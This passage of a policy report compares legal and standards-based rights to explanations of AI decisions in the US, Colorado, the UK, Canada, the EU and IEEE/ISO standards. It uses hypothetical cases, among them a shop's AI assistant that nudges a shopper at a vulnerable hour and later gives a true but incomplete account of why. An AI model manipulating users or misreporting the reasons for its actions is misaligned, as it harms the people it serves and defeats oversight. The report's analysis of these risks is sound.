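Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added a right to reasons in 1976. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or say that they are available on request. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. Applicants can sue a lender that breaks these rules, a right that the texts from the expert group, the OECD and UNESCO do not provide.

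The reasons can lack detail. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. The applicant's letter might therefore read "length of employment; excessive obligations in relation to income". He would learn which factors hurt his application, but not that he would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt.

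The commentary also lets lenders pick the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Depending on which average the lender uses, the letter could lawfully give either his short time in the job or his debts as the main reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, applied these rules to AI in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). It held that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithms are, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. Lenders that used explanation software had to be able to verify that its approximations were accurate. On this reading, a bank that cannot identify the real reasons for its model's decisions may not use the model to refuse people credit. The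 European expert group would have allowed such a bank to offer records and audits instead.

A further circular, reprinted in the Federal Register (2024), dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form. If an algorithm rejected someone because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate explanation. The circular also distinguished the credit act from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Under the reporting act, a job seeker turned down partly because of a background report learns who supplied the report and how to dispute it, but the employer doesn't have to tell him why it rejected him. If the screening software used only his CV, he may not receive even this limited information.

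On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular and dozens of other documents, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a bulletin from the law firm WBK, lists "multiple guidance items" on credit refusals by AI among the withdrawn documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau argued that guidance exceeding the law was unlawful and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where this reduced the compliance burden.

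The withdrawal did not change the act or Regulation B. A bank must still give the applicant specific reasons, and the applicant can still argue in court that a model's complexity does not excuse the bank from giving them. But he no longer has a federal agency's published view to support that argument.

### Colorado replaces its duty to explain

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would have required organisations to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

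| After an adverse decision | 2024 act, never implemented | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The principal reasons, and how the system contributed | A plain-language description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Data | Types and sources of data | Types, categories and sources of personal data, on request |
| Correction | A chance to correct wrong personal data | Instructions for correcting wrong personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
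| Human review | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The new clause drops the words "principal reasons," so an employer might satisfy it by writing, "We rejected your application, and a ranking system placed you below the candidates we interviewed." The act does require that whoever reviews a decision have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output. This gives the reviewer something close to an explanation, but the person challenging the decision has no clear right to one.

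The loan applicant is better off than the job seeker because the federal credit rules still apply. If a Denver bank's federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, the bank can send him one letter, which would give the reasons for the refusal and state that software influenced it. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. The act's wording is narrower. It requires the bank to disclose the types and sources of data on request and to tell him how to ask for the data itself.

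Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, which may still make the required description more informative. The office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the office, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The complaint about timing is fair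 because companies would otherwise have only weeks to study the final rules. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, though many systems may fall outside them, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

Colorado's act does not require the shop to tell the shopper why its assistant recommended the tracker or why the message came at one in the morning, because the act excludes advertising, marketing and "differentiated product recommendations" from the decisions it covers.

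## Non-governmental frameworks and technical standards

Human rights groups, universities and engineering associations have also written frameworks for AI, some before the OECD governments agreed on theirs. These frameworks do not by themselves bind a bank or shop that uses AI. But the engineering associations gave more specific advice than most governments on AI that influences people without their noticing, and they listed features an assessor can check for to judge whether a system is transparent.

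### Two declarations from 2018

Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, led the drafting of the *Toronto Declaration* (2018) on equality and discrimination in machine learning. It asks governments to disclose where they use such systems and to explain clearly how the systems reach decisions. It also asks them to avoid black-box systems that cannot meet meaningful standards of accountability, and not to use them at all in high-risk settings. A benefits office that stopped a family's payments, for example, could not excuse itself by saying that nobody understands the software. The declaration says companies should tell people when a system has discriminated against them and how to challenge the result. It has no section on autonomy or manipulation.

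The *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the Université de Montréal launched after public workshops, requires that a system's creators be able to understand how it works if its decisions affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation. It also states that the people affected should get a justification in language they understand, giving the most important factors and taking the same form as the justification we would demand from a human. By that standard, a bank's letter refusing a loan should explain more than "the score was too low", as a loan officer would be expected to do in person.

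On autonomy, the Montreal Declaration opposes using AI to impose a way of life on people, spread lies, or create dependence by capturing their attention or imitating humans in confusing ways. The shop's assistant did not clearly do any of these things, so the shopper would have to rely on the general principle that AI should increase people's control over their lives.

### *Ethically Aligned Design*

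The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. In 2019 it published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of nearly 300 pages by volunteer experts whose views are not necessarily the association's own. The project's leaders included Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, all members of the European expert group.

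Under the book's principle of transparency, the basis of a particular decision should "always be discoverable". This is firmer than the European group's "to the extent possible", but it leaves open who should be able to discover it. The volunteers admitted that some systems may not be explainable in simple terms. They recommended new standards with testable levels of transparency, and suggested giving care robots a "why-did-you-do-that button".

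The chapter on emotions is closer to the shopper's case than anything in the official texts discussed so far. It discusses the "nudge", the term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised for subtly changing people's behaviour. IEEE's volunteers wanted users to opt in to nudging, recognise different kinds of nudges, check the facts behind them, and consciously accept or reject them. They also wanted systems to keep records so that users could find out "how, why, and by whom they were nudged". They said companies should not collect data that could reveal how susceptible someone is to a nudge unless that person has opted in.

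The shop went against nearly all of this advice. Its profile of the shopper recorded when she was easiest to persuade, and she could not reject the nudge because she did not know about it. If the shop had followed the advice, she could have seen why the message arrived at one in the morning and decided whether she still wanted the tracker.

Consent is the weak point, because a shop could ask new customers to tick a box for "personalised advice" and treat this as permission for every later message. The volunteers partly foresaw this and encouraged further protection where consent may not be enough to prevent exploitation, but they did not specify that protection. They also defined manipulation as influence intended to control or modify another person's actions, which is broad enough to include a doctor urging a patient to stop smoking. Banning everything that fits this definition would make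 little sense, which may be why they relied on consent.

The book rules out psychological manipulation by systems that form intimate relationships with users, such as companion robots, unless users know about and agree to it. Designers should also acknowledge publicly that these systems can cause attachment and interfere with human relationships.

The advice on deception is more permissive. A system may deceive someone for that person's own benefit, for example in elder care, if the designer justifies the deception and an outside authority certifies the justification. A care robot might tell a confused patient that the bus home will come soon. Asking for the patient's consent would reveal the deception, so the safeguard depends entirely on the outside authority. The volunteers also accepted that a system for emotional therapy may need to hide its workings from the user, as long as responsible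 parties can inspect it. This is in tension with their recommendation, a page earlier, that systems affecting well-being should offer explanations on demand.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE's *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001-2021, published in 2022) puts the recommendation for testable levels into practice. IEEE describes its scope as including systems that can cause psychological or economic harm, so a shopping assistant could be covered even though it endangers nobody's life.

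Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft they helped to write. They define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the person receiving it. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. The draft has separate scales for five groups:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
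- safety certifiers
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). A well-designed product of the time would already meet level 1, and the higher levels require more than common practice. At each level, the assessor decides only whether the required feature is demonstrably present.

The table applies the draft's levels for users to two imaginary products, a robot that reminds an elderly woman to take her medicine and the shop's chatbot. It uses the shortened version of the levels that Winfield and colleagues give for robots.

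| Level | Requirement | Care robot | Shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the system behaves in different circumstances | A booklet explains that the robot phones her daughter after two missed reminders | A help page explains that the chatbot bases recommendations on earlier conversations |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A simulation on a tablet shows what happens if she skips a pill | A demonstration shows how recommendations change when the customer profile changes |
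| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | "I phoned your daughter because you missed two reminders." | "I recommended the tracker because you often wake at night." |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | "If you fell, I would call for help." | "If you slept well, I would not recommend a tracker." |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | – | – |

The levels for users are not cumulative. A robot could answer questions without coming with a manual, so the assessor lists the levels it meets instead of giving a single mark.

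The levels for accident investigators build on each other. The first requires a recording of the situation around the robot, the second a log of its sensor readings, commands and movements, and the third a log in a standard format that includes its main decisions. The fourth adds the reasons for those decisions, and the fifth adds tools for viewing the log. The fourth level addresses a problem with driverless cars. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the cars' recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

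Winfield and colleagues demonstrate a full assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. It meets levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. It meets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It meets level 2 for each of the three expert groups because it has safety documents, a data log and an assessment of its ethical risks.

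A company can also use the scales before it builds a system. In a second example, a maker of cleaning robots for hospitals sets a target for each group. For users and accident investigators, it also records why it needs nothing higher. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. An organisation that follows this method must justify leaving out an explanation, which the European group's self-assessment list does not require.

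### What a high score leaves open

The European group wanted a "suitable explanation", and the OECD wanted "meaningful information". A bank can argue at length about whether its letter is suitable, but an assessor can quickly check whether a robot has a "why" function. Because each group has its own scale, a company also cannot present a detailed file for regulators as openness towards customers. A product complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling it "compliant" without saying more would be misleading.

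A system can have an explanation function that gives unfaithful answers. In 2021 the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot built on a large language model can now answer almost any such question fluently, whether or not the answer reflects what produced its behaviour. The chatbot's reply about waking at night is true, but it omits the timing and the sales target. An assessor who checks only that the function works would not notice the omission. The draft counts only honest information as transparency, so its definition should exclude the reply if it is deceptive.

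The draft's "why" function also works only when someone asks, and the shopper had no reason to ask. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes another scale, on which a system reaches level 2 only if it recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Such a system would suit her better, although the shop would still decide which behaviour it should explain.

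*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds gaps in the IEEE standard's example of a medical diagnosis system. In that example, doctors should be able to ask "why?" and "what if?", but the assessment does not record whether the system indicates its confidence or whether doctors can ask why it chose one diagnosis over another. The refused applicant's question is of this last kind, since he wants to know why he was refused when his neighbour was not.

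The medical example treats doctors as the users, which suggests that the loan officer would be the user of the bank's software and the applicant would belong to the general public. The draft's first two levels for the public require a system to identify itself as a machine and provide information about the data it collects, but not to give the applicant reasons for a decision. A bank could therefore score well for users while giving the applicant no reasons for its refusal, a gap that ALTAI's questions also leave.

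A transparent product is not necessarily a good one. RoboTED's risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cares about them. The manual is given credit for transparency because it warns parents of these dangers, even though the warning does not change how the bear behaves.

### Standards on nudging and simulated empathy

In June 2017, IEEE approved P7008, a project to develop a standard on nudging. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, a call for volunteers, describes systems that choose whom to nudge, adapt their methods to each person and learn from the results. It also describes a planned framework based on "informed, non-coerced choice". An early project page, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defines nudges as open or hidden "suggestions or manipulations" designed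 to influence a user's behaviour or emotions.

IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* is still unfinished more than nine years after the project was approved, so organisations have no IEEE standard on nudging to meet yet. The project's authorisation was originally due to expire at the end of 2021, according to the form for the *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017). The draft's current scope covers how organisations design, monitor and evaluate such systems, and it would require them to produce evidence that they took adequate steps to prevent harm.

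IEEE 7014, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), covers systems that imitate aspects of human empathy, including by identifying or responding to people's emotions. IEEE says the standard is meant to help people flourish and to protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation". A shop's AI assistant would fall within this description if it recognised that a shopper had had a bad day and adjusted its message.

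A second text, IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), addresses general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or "co-pilots". The board approved it in February 2026, and MyStandards' *Standard IEEE 7014.1-2026* (2026) gives 12 June as its publication date. In IEEE's terminology, a recommended practice sets out what organisations should do, whereas a full standard sets out what they must do to claim compliance.

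### The ISO/IEC specification on explainability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards together through national member bodies. In September 2025 they published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254). It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. A list of the neural network's parameters would satisfy NIST's first principle, but it would not meet this definition if the audience were the applicant.

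The document is a guide to methods and has no scale like IEEE 7001's. It classifies explanations by features such as completeness, depth, form and intended audience, then covers techniques ranging from models people can read directly to explanations produced after the fact. It lists the "AI subject" separately from the "AI user", so the applicant is treated as a separate party from the bank. One section covers how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations, and an annex covers concerns and limitations. A test that checks only whether a feature is present misses these subjects. But the specification leaves the choice of method to the organisation, and a bank makes no commitment to the applicant by reading it.

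### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Critics object that companies dominate standards bodies and that the public has to pay to read the standards. Companies have the staff and money for years of meetings, and they gain from rules that their products already meet. StandICT.eu's *IEEE* notes that any expert may contribute to a working group, but voting requires an annual membership or a fee for each ballot. ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for the explainability specification. An applicant whose bank claimed to follow it would have to pay that much or find a library copy to check the claim.

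IEEE's main texts in this field, IEEE 7001 and 7014, are free to download, so the objection about price does not apply to them. The objection about industry dominance is also weaker for IEEE 7001 than for standards in general. Nine of the thirteen people who wrote the paper on the draft worked at universities, and one of the other four worked at Synchrony Financial, an American lender. However, the vote on the final text was not limited to these thirteen people, so their employers do not show who voted.

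Defenders of non-governmental standards argue that the engineers who build AI systems know which requirements can be tested, and that following the standards is usually voluntary. This argument is weaker where legislators leave the details to standards bodies, as the EU does with the European standards meant to support duties under its AI Act. A small consumer group may then have to follow technical committees for years to influence what "transparent" means in practice.

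## Practical rules for organisations in the United Kingdom and Canada

Britain and Canada have told organisations what to put in an explanation and when to send it. The British guidance is advisory and covers any organisation, such as a bank, that uses AI to make decisions about people. The Canadian directive is compulsory but applies only to the federal government.

### Six types of explanation

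In April 2018 the British government asked for guidance on explaining AI decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They published "Explaining decisions made with AI" in May 2020, according to *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (Hackston, 2021). The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance is not a statutory code. A bank that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaks the underlying rules, such as the duty in the UK's version of the GDPR to give people information about the logic of fully automated decisions. The guidance is broader than that duty because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI.

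ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation and divides each into process and outcome. An outcome-based explanation covers what happened in one particular decision. A process-based explanation covers how the organisation designed, tested and supervises the system. The refused loan applicant, whose bank uses the simple points formula, might receive the following:

| Type | Process | Outcome |
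|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "We chose a points formula because customers can check it." | "You scored 54 and we lend at 60. Your debts of €12,000 cost you 18 points, and one year in your job earned you only 2." |
| Responsibility | "Our credit team runs the formula, and the head of lending answers for it." | "To ask for a human review, write to the review team. It will reply within 14 days." |
| Data | "We based the formula on past loans and checked those records for errors." | "Your form and credit record show an income of €30,000, debts of €12,000 and one year in your job." |
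| Fairness | "Every year we compare the scores of different groups of customers." | "A person of another ethnicity with the same finances would also have scored 54." |
| Safety and performance | "In tests, the formula correctly predicted repayment for 88 borrowers in 100." | "The system was working normally when it scored you." |
| Impact | "Before we started, we studied how refusals affect people." | "You may apply again. With debts of €8,000, you would have received the loan." |

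The rationale gives the applicant more information than an American credit notice must, since it includes how much each factor counted. The data explanation would help him spot debts that belong to someone else.

The fairness statement is weaker than it sounds. The formula doesn't use ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity can't change the score. But foreign-born applicants may still score lower on average because they have spent less time in their current jobs. The ICO wants developers to look for such hidden proxies, but the applicant would learn of the problem only if the bank told him the results of its yearly comparison of groups.

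### Choosing what to send

In *Task 1*, the UK regulator ICO advises organisations to choose which types of explanation to give before they build or buy a system. A refusal letter that included every type would make the reason for the refusal hard to find. Organisations should start with rationale and responsibility, which most cases need. They should then add other types based on what matters in their sector and how badly a decision could affect someone, and record their reasons.

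For software that filters job applications, the ICO adds an explanation of fairness because past discrimination may have shaped the data. For software that looks for cancer in scans, it adds an explanation of safety and performance. It expects much less explanation from a luxury retailer that uses AI to sort customer complaints than from a hospital that uses it to decide which critically ill patients need attention first.

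ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* lists five further tasks:

- collect data with the later explanation in mind
- build a system from which staff can extract explanations
- turn its results into plain reasons
- train the staff who use it
- decide how to present the explanation

An organisation that uses a black box should make sure its explanation software represents the system reliably and accurately. The ICO also suggests presenting explanations in layers, with the priority types first and the others easy to reach.

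The advice on layers leaves a gap, because the ICO accepts that an organisation may not want to put the rationale or responsibility explanation in the first layer. The bank could open its letter with how carefully it tested the formula and put the reason for the refusal behind a link.

### What the citizens' juries preferred

Before writing the guidance, the ICO helped commission two citizens' juries, in which members of the public spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question and discussing it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied. The organisers chose 18 for Manchester and 18 for Coventry, roughly matching England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each juror received £500 for five days in February 2019.

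Expert witnesses argued for accuracy and for explanations. Alan Winfield, who later co-wrote the paper on IEEE's transparency standard, argued for explanations. The jurors then voted in each of four scenarios for one of three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully, system B was right 85% of the time and explained them partly, and system C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanations.

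| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors wanted a fast and correct answer and thought an explanation could come later. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came up in. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, learn how to do better next time and see proof that the system was not biased. The two juries disagreed only about recruitment. The Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors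 chose system B.

No scenario involved a loan, but a loan refusal resembles the recruitment case. The applicant has time to read an explanation and can act on it, for example by paying off debts, and the decision may be biased. The votes therefore give some support to explaining loan refusals, though only 36 people voted.

The design probably favoured accuracy. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge in their interim report, *Project explAIn* (2019), that the choice between explanation and accuracy may be a false one, which is also Rudin's view. They invented the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. System C would misdiagnose 5 patients in 100 and system A would misdiagnose 25, so the high vote for C is unsurprising. They also concede that the questions may have led jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. Someone with a wrong diagnosis might value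 an explanation more.

The two bodies drew up the six types themselves, based on their interpretation of the purposes that jurors mentioned, because nobody had asked the jurors what an explanation should contain or when it should be given.

In March 2019, the ICO and the Turing Institute also held three discussions with people from industry, government and charities. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from private organisations. Some senior managers said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacle was cost. Their claim is a reason to be wary of exceptions such as the OECD's "where feasible". Others warned that detailed explanations could expose trade secrets, reveal other people's data or help customers game the system.

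### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its data protection provisions are now in force. Under the earlier rules, an organisation could let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract made this necessary, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Act lifts this restriction for most decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. It also requires organisations to give people information about these automated decisions, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

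The change probably matters less to the loan applicant than to others, since his bank could often have relied on the exception for contracts. The duty to give him information is useful, but the Act does not specify that it must include the reasons for the refusal. The duty also applies only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A bank might try to avoid it by having an officer approve every score, but an officer who never reads the files would be unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

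ICO warns on its website that the 2020 guidance is under review because of the Act and may change. It has also consulted on new draft guidance about automated decisions. In its initial assessment of that draft's likely effects, ICO cites evidence that organisations are inconsistent about both transparency and meaningful human involvement, so the 2020 guidance has not produced uniform practice.

### How Canada scores a system

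Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and new federal systems have had to comply since April 2020. It would cover the family whose benefit stopped if a federal department ran the programme, but it does not cover banks or shops. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules apply to systems that support decisions as well as to those that make them, so a department must still comply when an officer signs the letter.

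Before launching a system, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The current version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to mitigate it. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that sets management rules for the government.

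Suppose a department wants software to decide whether to stop a family's benefit. The scores in the last column are invented:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The system has 90 of 169 points, or 53%. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%, so the system would be at Level III.

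The department then adds up its points for mitigation measures, such as consulting people, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. The maximum is 77 points, and if the department reaches 80% of that, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. With 61 points (79%), the department gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III, but one more point (81%) reduces the risk score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

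Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but a single point can determine whether a human has to make the final decision, as at Level III, or the software can stop the benefit by itself, as at Level II. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. On risk questions, a department that has not investigated a danger may therefore score better than one that has found it.

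Outside experts provide some protection against this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they must review projects at Levels II, III and IV. But if a department scores its own system at Level I, no outside expert has to check that score.

### What explanation each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023 version) requires two kinds of explanation. For lower-impact systems, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact systems, it must also send a plain-language explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service.

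The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains the wording it had proposed the previous November, which the final text need not match in every detail:

| Level | Explanation | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | A published account of how the system works, including its data, criteria and principal factors | The system |
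| II | The published account, plus an individual explanation with every refusal | The system |
| III | As for Level II | A human |
| IV | As for Level II | A human |

The individual explanation would have to give the reason for the decision, the principal factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. It could describe the factors by saying how much weight certain ones had. The family might read, "The system gave most weight to a gap of $6,000 between the income you declared and your tax records. An officer compared the two figures and stopped your benefit." They could then check whether the tax records were right.

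This is more specific than the OECD's principle or the Council of Europe's treaty. It also depends heavily on the score. A system with 48 risk points is at Level II (28%), but enough mitigation would reduce its score to 40.8 and put it at Level I (24%). The directive would then entitle a family refused by that system only to the general explanation on a website.

The proposal also required notices about automation at Level I, which the 2023 version did not, but removed the duty to release government-owned source code. A typical family would benefit more from the notice than from the code, but losing the code would matter more to researchers, who might have used it to find a fault affecting thousands of families.

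### Do departments comply?

Much of the evidence comes from the government's own reviews. In the third review, which led to the 2023 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that the directive had no criteria for a "meaningful explanation" and that its approach to publishing explanations was unclear. Departments had therefore been required to provide meaningful explanations for several years without a definition of what that meant. According to the Secretariat's summary, consultation participants asked for stronger oversight, a public register of systems, and assessments that were better and easier to find. About 65% of the participants came from the federal government, so the criticism can't be attributed only to outsiders.

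The next review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The lack of such a requirement until then suggests that central checks had been weak.

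The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government had published an early version of an AI register by November 2025. Officials compiled it from published impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to questions in parliament and other records. The assessments alone evidently did not cover all of the government's AI. Some AI systems make no decisions about people and need no assessment, so the gaps do not prove that departments broke the rules.

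Even a complete set of assessments would show only what departments said about their systems. One assessment published by the Government of Canada covers a machine-learning model that helps officers prioritise Employment Insurance cases, and lists random manual checks among the precautions. Someone would have to read the refusal letters and ask claimants to find out whether they understand why they were refused.

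### Protection against manipulation

The ICO's *The principles to follow* asks organisations to consider how their systems can safeguard people's autonomy and ability to make "free and informed decisions". It does not define manipulation or advise against particular techniques. If the shop treated its choice of when and how to contact the shopper as a decision about her, the data and rationale explanations would reveal the months of stored chats and the reason for the message at one in the morning. But the shop could say that it only made a recommendation and that the decision was hers.

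The British guidance also has its own risk, because ICO gives reassurance or trust as a purpose of four of the six types of explanation: data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A letter about careful testing might reassure the loan applicant so well that he never checks whose debts the bank counted. Data scientists at the 2019 discussions saw a similar danger and said that explanations should not appease people by misrepresenting the reasons for a decision. The published principles accordingly call for a "truthful and meaningful explanation", which rules out invented reasons. But true statements can still distract people from the reason that matters, as the shop's did.

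The 2023 version of the Canadian directive has no rule against manipulation, although the impact assessment includes questions about effects on autonomy. In the fourth review, officials proposed listing unacceptable uses of AI in a separate directive on government services and technology. The first entry was the use of AI "to manipulate or deceive in a way that alters behaviour" and causes harm or affects people's autonomy and freedoms.

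The officials gave the example of a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, that spreads misinformation. The wording would also cover a benefits chatbot that used a claimant's anxiety to talk her out of appealing, even if everything it told her was true. The proposal would not help the shopper, because it applied only to the federal government's use of AI.

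## The right to an explanation in European Union law

The British duty to tell people about the logic of automated decisions comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016. Within the EU, the refused loan applicant may have a claim to an explanation under the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024. Of these laws, only the AI Act developed from the European expert group's guidelines.

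### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) responded to the guidelines on 8 April, the day the group released them. It supported all seven requirements, encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them, and called the group's work "valuable input" for future policy. It also noted that the guidelines created no new legal obligations. It kept the group's weak wording on explanations, "to the extent possible".

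In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its accompanying memorandum stated that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines. Recital 27 of the final act lists the seven requirements again and describes them as non-binding principles. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They help courts interpret it but create no duties by themselves.)

These texts document the guidelines' influence on the duties for high-risk systems, but not on the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Commission's proposal contained no such right, and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, writes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it "successfully called for" the right. This is a lobby group's account of its own success, but it is consistent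 with the timing. The "clear and meaningful explanations" of Article 86 resemble the guidelines' "suitable explanation", but they are at least as close to the "meaningful information" that the GDPR already required. The GDPR is older than the guidelines, so any influence between those two went from the GDPR to the guidelines.

### What the act kept and what it dropped

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, includes Annex III, which lists the sensitive uses that count as high-risk. The list covers software that filters job applications, decides on public benefits or assesses creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

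| Requirement of 2019 | Binding duty for high-risk systems | Left out or left voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and override it (Article 14) | A general duty to support users' own choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | – |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable and well-managed data (Article 10) | Privacy, which the GDPR covers |
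| Transparency | A technical file, automatic logs and instructions for deployers (Articles 11 to 13) | Openness about why an organisation uses the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of the data for bias (Article 10) | Diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | A quality management system (Article 17) | Independent audits of most systems in Annex III |

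The guidelines cover all AI systems, so the AI Act's narrower scope is itself a loss. A shopping assistant, for example, is not listed in Annex III, and only a few disclosure rules and the bans in Article 5 apply to it.

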